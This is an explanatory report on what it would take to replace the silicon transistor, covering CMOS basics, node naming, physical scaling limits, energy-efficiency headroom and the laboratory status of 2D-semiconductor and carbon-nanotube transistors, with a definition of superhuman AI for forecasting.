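# Replacing the silicon transistor: how long it would take, with and without superhuman AI

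## What is today's transistor, and what would count as replacing it?

The silicon field-effect transistor is the electrical switch that makes up almost every computer chip, including the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). A voltage on one terminal turns a current on or off, and these two states represent the 1s and 0s of digital data. Laboratories have built switches from other materials, including carbon nanotubes and crystals a few atoms thick, and some that work on other physical principles, but no chipmaker uses any of them for advanced processors. How long a changeover would take, and whether AI more capable than human engineers could shorten it, depends on what counts as a replacement. That is hard to define without knowing how today's transistor works and how factories make it.

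### How the switch works

In a field-effect transistor, charge travels from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. A very thin insulating layer separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate, whose voltage controls whether the channel conducts.

In the simplest n-type transistor, the source and drain are silicon with a little phosphorus in it, which contributes spare electrons. The silicon between them contains boron instead and has almost no free electrons, so almost no current flows when the gate is at zero volts. A positive voltage on the gate pulls electrons up against the insulator. Once the gate voltage exceeds a value called the threshold voltage, these electrons form a continuous thin layer from source to drain, and current flows. The layer disappears when the voltage is removed. A p-type transistor has boron at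 the ends and phosphorus in the middle, and it conducts when its gate voltage is low.

*The Future of the Transistor*, a survey by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes an ideal transistor as one that carries as much current as possible when on, carries none when off, and switches as fast as possible. Real devices fall short on all three; below the threshold voltage, for instance, the current falls exponentially but never quite reaches zero, and engineers call what remains leakage.

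The standard way to build logic is CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor), which wires n-type and p-type transistors together in pairs. For example, a NAND gate is a small logic circuit that outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. ("Gate" here means the whole circuit, not the part of a transistor with the same name.) It takes four transistors, and each input goes to one of each type. The two n-type transistors are in series between the output and ground, so both must conduct to complete that path. The two p-type transistors are in parallel between the output and the power supply, so only one needs to conduct.

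| Input A | Input B | n-type path to ground | p-type path to supply | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | broken | complete | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | broken | complete | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | broken | complete | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | complete | broken | 0 |

In every row exactly one path is complete, so when the circuit is at rest, no current except leakage flows straight from supply to ground. Logic that used only n-type transistors drew current whenever its output was 0, and CMOS replaced it in the 1980s. *Teaching Sand to Think*, an essay on chips and AI in the magazine Arena, notes that engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. It also reports that one Nvidia AI package has more than 200 billion transistors.

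A successor therefore needs good transistors of both types to work in CMOS, so a material that makes excellent n-type transistors but poor p-type ones is not enough.

### Planar, FinFET, nanosheet

The silicon transistor has already changed shape twice. In the planar transistor, the channel lay flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate covered its top. As engineers moved the source and drain closer together, the gate lost control of the current and leakage grew. They responded with the FinFET, whose channel is an upright fin of silicon with the gate on three sides. Intel began producing it in 2011. The nanosheet transistor, also called gate-all-around, replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and puts the gate on all four sides of each. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its first nanosheet process, N2,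 in the last quarter of 2025. The silicon in both FinFETs and nanosheets is about 5 nanometres (nm) thick, according to the trade site SemiWiki.

Chipmakers also changed the transistor's materials. They stretched the silicon crystal so that electrons moved through it more easily, and in 2007 Intel replaced the silicon dioxide insulator under the gate with one based on hafnium. SemiAnalysis credits the stretching with a 70% gain in electron mobility and a 35% gain in switching speed. But the channel remained silicon, and a gate voltage still controlled the current through it.

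### What a node name means

"N2" is the name of a node, a generation of manufacturing process. Node names sound like lengths because they used to be lengths. Until the mid-1990s, the length of a transistor's gate was nearly equal to half the distance from one metal wire to the next, and the node was named after that figure. Each generation shrank it by about 30%, so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, which Bohr wrote when he was a senior process engineer at Intel, gives the old sequence: 90 nm, 65 nm, 45 nm, 32 nm.

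Node names later stopped matching the transistor's dimensions. The journalist Samuel Moore reports in *The Node Is Nonsense* that transistors of the 130-nm node had 70-nm gates, while Intel's 22-nm FinFETs had 26-nm gates and fins 8 nm wide. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* calls the node name "a generational technology label".

Gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, is a more informative measure than the node name. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives figures for future nodes from the roadmap published by Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the large chipmakers. (After N2 the names switch to ångströms, tenths of a nanometre, so A14 is nominally 1.4 nm and A10 is 1 nm.) Gate pitch is about 48 nm at N2, 45 nm at A14 and 42 nm at A10, so it falls by an eighth while the nominal size halves. The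 standard blocks from which designers assemble logic also get shorter, from about 132 nm to 98 nm. Together, these changes shrink the footprint by roughly 35% from N2 to A10, compared with 75% if the names were actual lengths.

Node names are also a poor way to compare processes from different companies. The same article puts the gate pitch of Intel's 18A at 50 nm and that of TSMC's N3 at 45 nm, although 18A's name implies a smaller size. Within one company, the names do show the order of generations. A "1 nm" node doesn't mean that silicon transistors have reached an atomic limit on their size, even though 1 nm is only about five silicon atoms across.

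### How a factory makes a chip

Manufacturers purify silicon, melt it and grow it into a single cylindrical crystal. They slice the crystal into wafers and polish them until the remaining bumps are smaller than an atom. The wafers then go to a fab, a factory that builds chips on them layer by layer.

Each layer takes some combination of the same few operations. One machine deposits a thin film. A lithography machine then projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Etching removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and another machine may fire boron or phosphorus atoms into selected regions to set how those regions conduct electricity. Polishing flattens the surface for the next layer. According to Arena, a leading-edge chip can have as many as a hundred layers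 and take thousands of steps to make.

Manufacturers build the transistors first, at the bottom of the chip, because the channels are part of the wafer's own crystal and because making transistors takes high temperatures. They then add more than a dozen layers of metal wiring on top. Adding a second layer of transistors above the first is a problem because the temperatures needed to make good silicon devices can ruin whatever is underneath. A new channel material has a related problem, because it goes in near the start of the process and has to survive the remaining steps.

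When the last layer is done, the fab tests the wafer, and the working chips go on to cutting and packaging. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Suppose a chip has 100 billion transistors, all of them necessary, each with the same small independent chance of being faulty. For the whole chip to have an even chance of working, each transistor's chance of being faulty must be no more than about one in 144 billion. Designers can tolerate a higher fault rate by adding spare circuits and by selling partly defective chips as lesser models. Still, a laboratory that reports 99 good transistors out of 100 has a fault rate nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above one in 144 billion.

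### Three kinds of change

People use "beyond silicon" to mean at least three different things, which would take such different amounts of time that one forecast can't usefully cover them all.

The next candidate is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, a new shape of transistor that still has silicon channels. It stacks the n-type and p-type devices instead of placing them side by side, and it is difficult to make. *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs* describes two ways to build it. Both devices can be made in one continuous process on one wafer, or they can be made on separate wafers that are then bonded. TSMC has shown a working CFET inverter, the simplest CMOS circuit, at a 48-nm gate pitch, and imec's roadmap lists the CFET as a contender for production around 2033.

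Another option is to keep the same kind of switch but change the channel material. A carbon nanotube or a 2D semiconductor (a crystal that conducts in a layer a few atoms thick) replaces the silicon strip. The transistor still has a source, a drain and a gate, and n-type and p-type devices still pair up as CMOS. So "beyond silicon" does not mean the same thing as "beyond CMOS", though writers often use the terms interchangeably. The wafer underneath may well still be silicon. One common method grows the 2D crystal elsewhere, then places it on a silicon wafer.

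The last is a switch that works on a different principle. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Beyond CMOS* (2023), a survey by the engineers' professional association, describes computing hardware as a set of layers. The bottom layer is the state variable, the physical quantity that represents a bit, which in CMOS is electric charge. The layers above it are the device and its materials, then the data encoding, then the architecture. A nanotube transistor changes the material but still uses charge to represent bits, whereas a device that stores its bit in the magnetic orientation of electrons changes the state variable. According to the roadmap, such devices may need non-binary data or non-Boolean logic, and therefore new architectures. Not all beyond-CMOS research is meant to replace CMOS. imec's *Logic CMOS scaling* presents the centre's own beyond-CMOS work,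 which includes quantum computing, as a complement to CMOS circuits.

Official taxonomies do not always separate the three. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2015), the predecessor of the IEEE document, sorted new logic devices by whether their structure or material was novel and whether their information carrier was charge. That scheme puts new structures and new materials in the same category. Estimating how long a replacement would take requires separating them, because the industry has changed the shape of its silicon transistors twice but has never moved advanced logic to a channel made of a wholly different crystal.

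Replacing the silicon transistor means at least a new channel material. A silicon CFET does not count, however much it improves the chip, because it belongs to the path the industry would follow if it kept silicon. Buyers care about speed, power and price, not what the channel is made of. That doesn't make the CFET a replacement, but it is a good reason to ask later how much a new material would gain.

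A CFET with 2D channels is hard to classify because it changes both the transistor's shape and its material. A group from Peking University showed one at the 2022 International Electron Devices Meeting, the field's main yearly conference. The device stacks two transistors, one with a tungsten diselenide channel and the other with molybdenum disulfide, and the group used it to build a half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits. SemiAnalysis reports 44% less area and 8% better performance than a conventional flat layout. The device counts as a replacement by the channel test. But the area saving presumably comes mostly from the stacking, which a silicon CFET would share, so the 44% is weak evidence for the material.

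A chip can also combine silicon transistors with new ones. Researchers are working on transistors made from atom-thin semiconductors that sit among the metal wiring, above the ordinary silicon transistors. If the silicon transistors still do the main logic, the new ones haven't replaced them.

### Five finishing lines

Even with the device fixed, "how long?" has no single answer. At least five events could stop the clock.

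| Finishing line | What has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| First device | One transistor with the new channel switches in a laboratory |
| First working processor | A circuit of many such transistors runs a program |
| First product | A company sells an advanced processor, from volume production, whose logic runs on the new transistors |
| All new advanced chips | Every leading-edge logic chip that leaves a fab uses them |
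| Half of installed AI compute | They supply half the computing power of the AI chips in service worldwide |

Carbon nanotubes have already crossed the first two lines. Moore mentions that Subhasish Mitra and H.-S. Philip Wong of Stanford developed the first computer built with them. After more than thirty years of research, nanotubes have still not crossed the third line. Someone who says nanotube computing has arrived and someone who says it may never arrive can both be right, because they may be referring to different lines.

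The nanosheet, which is only a new shape, shows the same spread on a smaller scale. Samsung put it into its 3-nm process in 2022. TSMC followed more than three years later with N2, and still offers N3 and several older FinFET processes. So the nanosheet is in products but has not yet taken over all new advanced chips. Rules of thumb about the industry's pace also need a stated start and finish. Sri Samavedam of imec has said that a concept usually takes about 20 years to go from demonstration to manufacturing, which covers roughly the first line to the third and leaves out the last two.

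The fifth line also depends on how fast the installed computing power for AI grows. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip uses the new transistor and no old chip retires. When the total computing power has doubled, the old chips supply half of it, so the wait is one doubling time. Retiring old chips shortens the wait, and a gradual switch lengthens it. The last two lines can also be reached in the opposite order. If makers of AI chips adopt the new transistor well before makers of phone processors do, half of AI compute could run on it while many new advanced chips still use silicon.

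### What "superhuman AI" means

Superhuman AI here means AI that does every thinking task in chip research better and faster than the best human experts. It reads the literature, proposes materials, runs simulations, designs circuits, picks the next experiment and interprets the measurements. It has no robots, so for physical work it has to send instructions to people and existing machines and wait for them to finish.

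Stanford University calls chip design "primarily an intellectual task" and fabrication "primarily a physical effort", and the definition relies on that difference. But fabs also employ many engineers, and much of their work is intellectual, such as deciding which temperature to try or working out why one corner of the wafer keeps failing. Under the definition, the AI does all of this thinking, but not physical work such as heating the furnace, growing the crystal or pouring the concrete for the building. It is a stronger assumption that the AI also commands robots able to do the physical work, and anyone who relies on it in a forecast has to explain where the robots come from and how long they take to build.

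## Why does silicon reach a limit, and how much could a successor gain?

Silicon reaches a limit because a shorter transistor needs a thinner channel, and electrons move poorly through very thin silicon. A material that still conducts well when only a few atoms thick would avoid this problem. A second limit, on how sharply any gate can cut off a current, depends on temperature rather than the channel material. This limit keeps supply voltages high, and a chip's energy use rises with the square of its voltage.

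### How a short channel leaks

When a transistor is off, the channel is an energy barrier between the source and the drain. Heat gives the electrons in the source a spread of energies, and only the few with enough energy to cross the barrier reach the drain. The gate controls the current by raising and lowering the barrier.

The drain also has a voltage, and its electric field extends a short distance into the channel. In a long transistor, this field fades before it reaches the barrier near the source. When the drain is closer, its field lowers the barrier even though the gate voltage hasn't changed. The number of electrons that can cross grows exponentially as the barrier falls, so a small drop lets through many times more current. Engineers call this effect drain-induced barrier lowering and measure it as the shift in threshold voltage for each volt on the drain. At 100 millivolts (mV)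 per volt, a drain at 0.7 volts shifts the threshold by 70 mV, which raises leakage roughly tenfold.

The remedy is to keep every part of the channel close to the gate. FinFETs and nanosheets do this with gates on several sides, and a thinner channel does it by removing the paths farthest from the gate. The electrostatic scale length, λ, describes how far the drain's field penetrates. *Ab Initio Device-Driven Screening of Sub-1-nm Thickness Oxide Semiconductors* (2024), a computer search for new channel materials, gives this formula for silicon:

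λ = √(t_ch × t_ox × ε_ch / ε_ox)

Here t_ch and t_ox are the thicknesses of the channel and the gate insulator, and ε_ch and ε_ox are their permittivities, which describe how strongly each material responds to an electric field. As a rule, the gate should be at least six scale lengths long. A 12-nm gate, the shortest assumed for silicon in the search, therefore needs a scale length of about 2 nm.

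A single layer of a 2D semiconductor is about 0.7 nm thick, compared with about 5 nm for the silicon in today's transistors. With the same insulator and permittivities, the scale length shrinks by a factor of √(5/0.7), or about 2.7. A 4.5-nm gate would therefore control the 2D channel as well as a 12-nm gate controls the silicon one.

In practice the advantage is smaller. Silicon bonds chemically to its insulator, but a 2D crystal has no free bonds on its surface, so a gap of about 0.14 nm remains between the crystal and the insulator. The gap behaves almost like a vacuum. Pourfath and Grasser (2025), in *Device-scaling constraints imposed by the van der Waals gap*, calculated that it weakens the gate as much as an extra 0.27 nm of silicon dioxide would. By the formula above, adding 0.27 nm to a 0.5-nm insulator cuts the 2D advantage from 2.7 times to about 2.2 times.

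The industry's roadmap for the years after 2030 allows the equivalent of 0.9 nm of silicon dioxide for everything between the gate and the moving charge, which makes the gap harder to accommodate. In silicon, the channel uses about 0.4 nm of that because the electrons sit slightly below the surface, and 0.5 nm remains for the insulator. In molybdenum disulfide (MoS2), the channel uses 0.3 nm and the gap 0.27 nm, which leaves 0.33 nm for the insulator. The gap helps block leakage into the gate, but a similar gap under the metal contacts obstructs the current that the transistor is supposed to carry. Pourfath and Grasser found that contacts with such a gap cannot meet the roadmap's resistance target. They suggest pairing 2D crystals with insulators that bond to them closely enough to remove the gap.

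Shortening the gate also saves only a limited amount of space, because the gate takes up only part of the gate pitch. The rest holds the contacts and the insulation beside the gate. If the pitch is 48 nm and the gate shrinks from 12 nm to 5 nm while everything else stays the same, the pitch falls by about 15%.

### Why silicon can't simply get thinner

Mobility is the speed that electrons reach per unit of electric field. In a thick silicon crystal at room temperature it is about 1,400 cm²/V·s (square centimetres per volt-second), but it is much lower in a very thin sheet. One reason is that a thin sheet squeezes the electrons into a smaller space, where they interact more strongly with the vibrations of the atoms and lose their direction more often.

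The other main cause is roughness. Squeezing an electron into a thin layer raises its energy, a quantum effect that creates an energy step wherever the sheet gets thinner. *Electron transport in a 1.6 nm-thick double-gated (100) silicon nanosheet* (Mansoori, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Texas at Dallas and TSMC, calculates that silicon's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron for conduction, is 1.40 electronvolts (eV) in a sheet four crystal cells thick and 1.52 eV in a sheet of three cells. Roughly half of the 0.12-eV difference comes from the conducting electrons, so a patch that is one cell too thin creates a step more than twice their typical thermal energy of 0.026 eV. The same patch would hardly matter in a thick channel.

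Mansoori and colleagues calculated a mobility of about 200 for a 1.6-nm sheet with perfectly smooth surfaces and no defects. Experiments on films of that thickness have measured only 15 to 50, although one recent nanosheet transistor with a 1.5-nm channel reached about 100. These numbers are uncertain because the calculated mobility ranges from 160 to 1,060 depending on how the model treats vibrations at the surface, and because some experiments found higher mobility in films thinner than 1 nm than in the 1.6-nm films.

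Sources also disagree about how thin silicon can get before mobility declines. imec says that mobility and current start to fall dramatically in channels thinner than 10 nm, which is hard to reconcile with the 5-nm channels already in production. *Electron Transport in Silicon Nanowires* (Ramayya, 2008) simulated silicon wires and found that roughness dominates below 5 nm. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel's measurements on real nanosheet transistors showed no loss of mobility until the silicon was down to 3 nm, and good control of short-channel leakage below 4 nm.

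Those Intel transistors had gates 6 nm long, half the 12 nm in the example above. Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues (2026), in *Chips in the Flatland*, a review of 2D semiconductors, place silicon's limit at gate lengths near 10 nm. Intel's result suggests this is too pessimistic, and Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* claims "significant headroom" for silicon nanosheets. Intel has an interest in that conclusion, and its result comes from a few good laboratory transistors rather than a manufacturing process. But the same objection applies more strongly to the 2D devices. According to Trakarnvanich and colleagues, no published 2D transistor with a gate shorter than 10 nm has matched silicon on even three of five basic measures. They also report a mobility just over 100 for a recent MoS2 wafer, about the same as that of the best 1.5-nm silicon.

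So silicon probably has a few more generations left. imec plans to bring 2D channels into the main logic transistors only at the A2 node, after at least one generation of silicon CFETs.

### Tunnelling from source to drain

Even with perfect gate control, a very short channel leaks because electrons can pass through the barrier instead of over it. The probability of this quantum tunnelling falls exponentially as the barrier gets wider. Electrons also tunnel more easily in crystals where they have a lower effective mass, which means they accelerate more readily.

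A textbook formula gives a rough estimate of how narrow a barrier must be for tunnelling to matter. At room temperature, as many electrons tunnel through a flat barrier 0.3 eV high as climb over it when the barrier is about 5 nm wide in silicon, or about 3 nm in MoS2, whose electrons are about two and a half times as heavy. These estimates are consistent with Intel's success at 6 nm, but they could easily be off by a nanometre or two because real barriers have rounded tops and sloping sides.

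Some 2D materials fare worse. *Transistors based on Novel 2-D Monolayer Semiconductors Bi2O2Se, InSe, and MoSi2N4* (2024) describes simulations in which tunnelling already affected switching in transistors with 12-nm channels. The gates were only 1 nm long, however, so the barrier was probably much narrower than the channel. Choosing a successor involves a trade-off, because light electrons tend to give a material high mobility but also make it leak sooner.

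### The 60-millivolt limit

The number of electrons in the source with more than a given energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. For ten times as many electrons to cross, the barrier must fall by kT × ln 10, which is about 0.06 eV at room temperature (300 kelvin). Each millivolt on the gate can lower the barrier by at most 0.001 eV, so a tenfold change in current takes at least 60 mV of gate voltage.

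This calculation doesn't depend on the channel material, so silicon, carbon nanotubes and MoS2 all face the same limit, as long as the transistor works by letting warm electrons over a barrier. The limit rises with temperature, to 71 mV at 85 °C, which is realistic for a busy chip. Cooling with liquid nitrogen would lower it to 15 mV, but refrigeration also takes energy.

Real transistors need somewhat more than 60 mV for each tenfold change in current because part of the gate voltage is lost before it reaches the barrier. A thinner channel reduces that loss. Suppose a silicon transistor needs 70 mV per tenfold change and its successor needs 62 mV. Reducing the current from fully on by a factor of 100,000 takes five tenfold steps, so the successor saves 40 mV. Lowering a 0.7-volt supply by that amount cuts switching energy by about 11%.

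The limit matters because small leaks add up across the billions of transistors on a modern chip. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. If each transistor leaked 10 nanoamperes, as some older flat transistors did, the chip would waste 520 watts even when idle. FinFETs with very low leakage reduce this to about 0.01 watts. But if designers then lowered the threshold by 240 mV so that the chip could run at a lower voltage, leakage would rise again. Even with ideal transistors, whose leakage rises tenfold for every 60 mV, it would be 10,000 times higher, or about 100 watts.

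In theory, a CMOS circuit can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its transistors then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues consider a voltage this low unrealistic for complex logic. They cite simulations in which circuits used the least energy at around 0.2 volts. They also cite an argument that practical chips need about 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage acceptable and 0.3 delivers enough current.

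### What a lower voltage saves

Each time a circuit changes state, it charges or discharges the gates and wires connected to it. A full cycle of charging and discharging takes energy equal to C × V², where C is the capacitance (the charge stored per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts cuts this energy roughly in half, because V² falls from 0.49 to 0.25.

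Today's silicon could run at 0.5 volts too, but it would be slower, because a lower voltage pushes less current through each transistor and the wires take longer to charge. A better channel would carry more current at the same voltage, so the chip could run at 0.5 volts without losing speed. A new material would save energy mainly by allowing this lower voltage, and the 60-mV limit makes it hard to go much below 0.5 volts.

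### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues give the most explicit estimate of how efficient CMOS could become. They add the energy used to switch transistors to the energy used to charge wires, then calculate how many 4-bit arithmetic operations a chip could perform per joule. They assign each quantity a range because nobody knows the best values engineers will reach.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
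| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Thermodynamic minimum plus a margin for reliability |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal 4-bit multiplier, then allowance for control circuits |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One wire per transistor switched |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the gate pitch, from the smallest imaginable to the roadmap's 38 nm for 2037 |
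| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Up to ten times better than today |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Just below the 0.2-volt optimum, up to the roadmap's projection |

A computer then draws random values from these ranges many times. The typical result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. A multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of digits, so Ho and colleagues divide by 16 for 16-bit numbers and get 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 manages about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. The uncertainty is large, and their summary on Epoch's website gives a range of 50 to 1,000. The page carried the same figures in May 2026.

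The H100 dates from 2022, so newer chips have already achieved part of the 200-fold gain. At the rate the paper quotes for graphics processors, a doubling every 2.7 years, chips would improve nearly threefold in four years and take about 21 years to achieve the full gain.

The estimate is an upper bound and a poor forecast. The middle of the ranges corresponds to a supply of about 0.25 volts, a gate pitch of about 10 nm and wires with a third of today's capacitance per metre. According to the paper, that capacitance has barely changed since 2007. If the gate pitch falls from 48 nm to the roadmap's 38 nm, the supply voltage drops from 0.7 to 0.6 volts and the capacitance per metre stays the same, the energy to charge a wire falls by a factor of only 1.7.

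Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published often-quoted estimates of how much hardware can still improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates about 2 orders of magnitude within the current paradigm and about 6 if chips approach Landauer's limit. Forethought derives these figures in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it labels a rough research note. The lower figure is Epoch's factor of 200, so it doesn't independently confirm Epoch's estimate.

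Landauer's limit is the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit. Erasing turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses. They must therefore receive at least kT × ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the logarithm, but the error is tiny compared with their ranges.) Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. For example, a NAND gate outputs 1 for three different input combinations, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output.

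At that minimum, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought assumes about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, because two 8-bit inputs become one 8-bit output and the intermediate steps lose a little more. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's 10¹³ or so.

This calculation leaves out wires, control circuits and any margin for reliability. Heat would randomly flip a switch that holds its bit with close to the minimum energy. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, which ordinary logic loses as heat. That margin alone reduces Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 4.5 and 5.5.

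### What a new channel could and couldn't change

Ho and colleagues exclude carbon nanotubes and other engineered nanomaterials from their definition of CMOS. The exclusion makes little difference to their result, because the channel material doesn't appear in their formula. A new channel could lower the voltage and allow a somewhat smaller transistor. At the roadmap's 38-nm pitch and 0.5 volts, charging a wire would take about 2.5 times less energy than today, and part of that gain would come from improvements in silicon itself. A successor that replaces only the channel should therefore improve efficiency by a factor of perhaps two or three.

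Larger gains need a different way of switching. If a device needed only 30 mV for each tenfold change in current, it could run at half the voltage with the same ratio of on to off current, and use a quarter of the energy. Such a device can't rely on warm electrons climbing over a barrier. One candidate, the tunnel transistor, switches by controlling tunnelling, which is a source of leakage in conventional transistors.

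Another approach keeps the transistor and changes the circuit. In adiabatic logic, the supply voltage rises and falls gradually, so less energy turns into heat in the transistors and wires and the circuit can recover some of the charge. Reversible logic also keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so Landauer's limit no longer applies. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents these methods as a way past the practical limits that ordinary CMOS is approaching. The circuits save energy by charging more slowly, which reduces their speed, and Ho and colleagues note that chips would need substantial redesign. But adiabatic logic can use silicon transistors, so the largest theoretical savings don't necessarily require a successor to silicon.

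### Wires, memory and heat

Much of a chip's energy goes into moving data. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which wires accounted for about half of switching energy, and they think the share has grown since. A new channel does not shorten the wires or reduce their capacitance per metre, although a lower voltage reduces the energy needed to charge them. At the midpoints of the ranges in their model, wires and transistors use about the same energy. Even a transistor that used no energy to switch would then only double the chip's efficiency.

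Memory is a larger use of energy. By the paper's figures, a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a single bit from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic. Chips compensate by using each number many times before fetching another. If a chip uses each number 500 times, memory and arithmetic take about the same energy, so a new transistor that halves the energy of the arithmetic saves only a quarter of the total. 2D transistors might eventually help with memory too, since they leak so little current that imec sees a use for them in DRAM built into the processor chip.

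Heat also limits the gain from denser transistors. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and its processor measures 814 square millimetres. Some of that power goes to the memory beside the processor, but the processor gives off tens of watts from every square centimetre. If a new transistor took up half the area and used the same energy per switch, the heat from each square centimetre would double at the same clock speed. Unless cooling improved, designers would have to slow the clock or leave part of the chip idle.

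## Which replacements exist, and how far has each got?

The two leading candidates for a new channel are 2D semiconductors and carbon nanotubes. Research groups have built simple processors from both, but with thousands of transistors rather than billions. Germanium and compounds such as gallium arsenide carry current well, but they lose much of that advantage when the channel gets very thin. Switches that work on other principles could in theory save more energy than any new channel material, but so far most carry too little current, run too slowly or need extreme cold.

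### 2D transistors in the laboratory

A 2D semiconductor is a crystal whose atoms bond strongly within each sheet and only weakly between sheets, so a single sheet can serve as a transistor's channel. Each sheet of molybdenum disulfide (MoS2) has a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulfur atoms. MoS2 makes good n-type transistors. For p-type transistors, researchers usually use a related crystal, tungsten diselenide (WSe2).

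Chipmakers can make both n-type and p-type transistors from the same silicon crystal by firing phosphorus or boron atoms into it. That method doesn't suit a sheet three atoms thick, so designers of 2D circuits set the threshold voltage in other ways, such as by choosing different metals for the gates.

Engineers compare transistors of different widths by the current each carries per micrometre (µm) of channel width. The industry roadmap's target for high-performance transistors in 2028 is 780 microamperes (µA) per micrometre. Several 2D transistors already exceed that, according to a review by Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Post-Moore two-dimensional integrated electronics for angstrom-nodes*.

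| Group | Type and channel | Channel length | Gate insulator | Current per µm | Gate voltage per tenfold change in current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunan University | p-type, WSe2 | 20 nm | 70 nm silicon nitride | 2,300 µA | Not given |
| Samsung | n-type, MoS2 | 30 nm | 10 nm hafnium oxide | 1,550 µA | Not given |
| Peking University | n-type, indium selenide | 20 nm | 2.6 nm hafnium oxide | 1,350 µA | 69 mV |
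| Peking University | n-type, MoS2 | 10 nm | 2.6 nm hafnium oxide | 1,220 µA | 78 mV |

The transistor with the highest current has the least practical design. Its gate controls the channel only weakly through 70 nm of silicon nitride, so switching it probably takes ten volts or more, compared with about 0.7 volts in a modern chip. The two Peking University transistors have much thinner insulators and come reasonably close to the 60-mV limit, so they are better evidence that a 2D channel could work in a real chip.

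Their p-type counterparts are further behind. Apart from the Hunan transistors, the best p-type devices in the review carry less than 450 µA per micrometre. Contacts are a large part of the difficulty. Metal tends to form an energy barrier where it meets a 2D crystal, and the remedies that work for n-type devices don't necessarily work for p-type ones. The Hunan group avoided this problem by placing a sheet of tin disulfide against the WSe2. Electrons move spontaneously from the WSe2 into the tin disulfide, leaving the WSe2 with a very high density of positive charge carriers.

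Most of these results come from a few exceptional transistors. Trakarnvanich and colleagues compare 2D devices with silicon on five measures, including how much the transistors vary across a sample of about 100. Such statistics don't yet exist for high-performance 2D devices with gates shorter than 10 nm.

The insulator is also improving. SciTechDaily's *One of the Thinnest Transistor Interfaces Yet Could Reshape Future Chips* describes an MoS2 transistor from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University and TSMC, with an insulator equivalent to about 1 nm of silicon dioxide. Insulators don't grow evenly on MoS2 because its surface has no free bonds for them to attach to, so the researchers added a buffer less than a nanometre thick between the MoS2 and the insulator. With the buffer, each extra tenth of a volt on the gate increased the current by up to about 45 µA per micrometre.

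### Both types on one wafer

In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC presented n-type and p-type 2D transistors on the same 300-mm wafer, the size that advanced fabs use. The gate pitch was 50 nm, close to the 48 nm of TSMC's N2 process. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026) describes the work as the first demonstration of both types at that pitch. The n-type channels were MoS2, and the p-type channels were WSe2 or tungsten disulfide.

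Other groups had already made 2D transistors with short channels, but usually with large contacts. The junction between the metal and the 2D sheet restricts the current, and a larger contact area partly compensates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer*. But large contacts take up the space that a short channel saves. Shen and colleagues report that a Nanjing University group had reached a gate pitch of 39 nm, but only with n-type transistors.

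Engineers normally deposit metal on top of the 2D sheet, and the arriving metal atoms can knock sulfur atoms out of the sheet and leave defects at the contact. As a remedy, researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology put a few atomic layers of titanium dioxide between the sheet and the metal, according to CNews' *В России появилась технология производства транзисторов в чипах без кремния* (2026).

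imec and its partners reversed the order instead. They first made trenches and filled them with tungsten to form the source and drain contacts. They then transferred the 2D sheet onto the finished tungsten, so the metal touched it only from below. Finally, they deposited the gate stack over the sheet, with the gate overlapping the contacts. A single exposure with extreme ultraviolet light was enough to print the pattern. The shortest channels were 28 nm long, and a cross-section of one transistor shows a contact 19 nm long.

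With this arrangement, both types of transistor turned off when the gate was at zero volts, as CMOS requires. The p-type WSe2 transistors performed nearly as well as the best laboratory devices.

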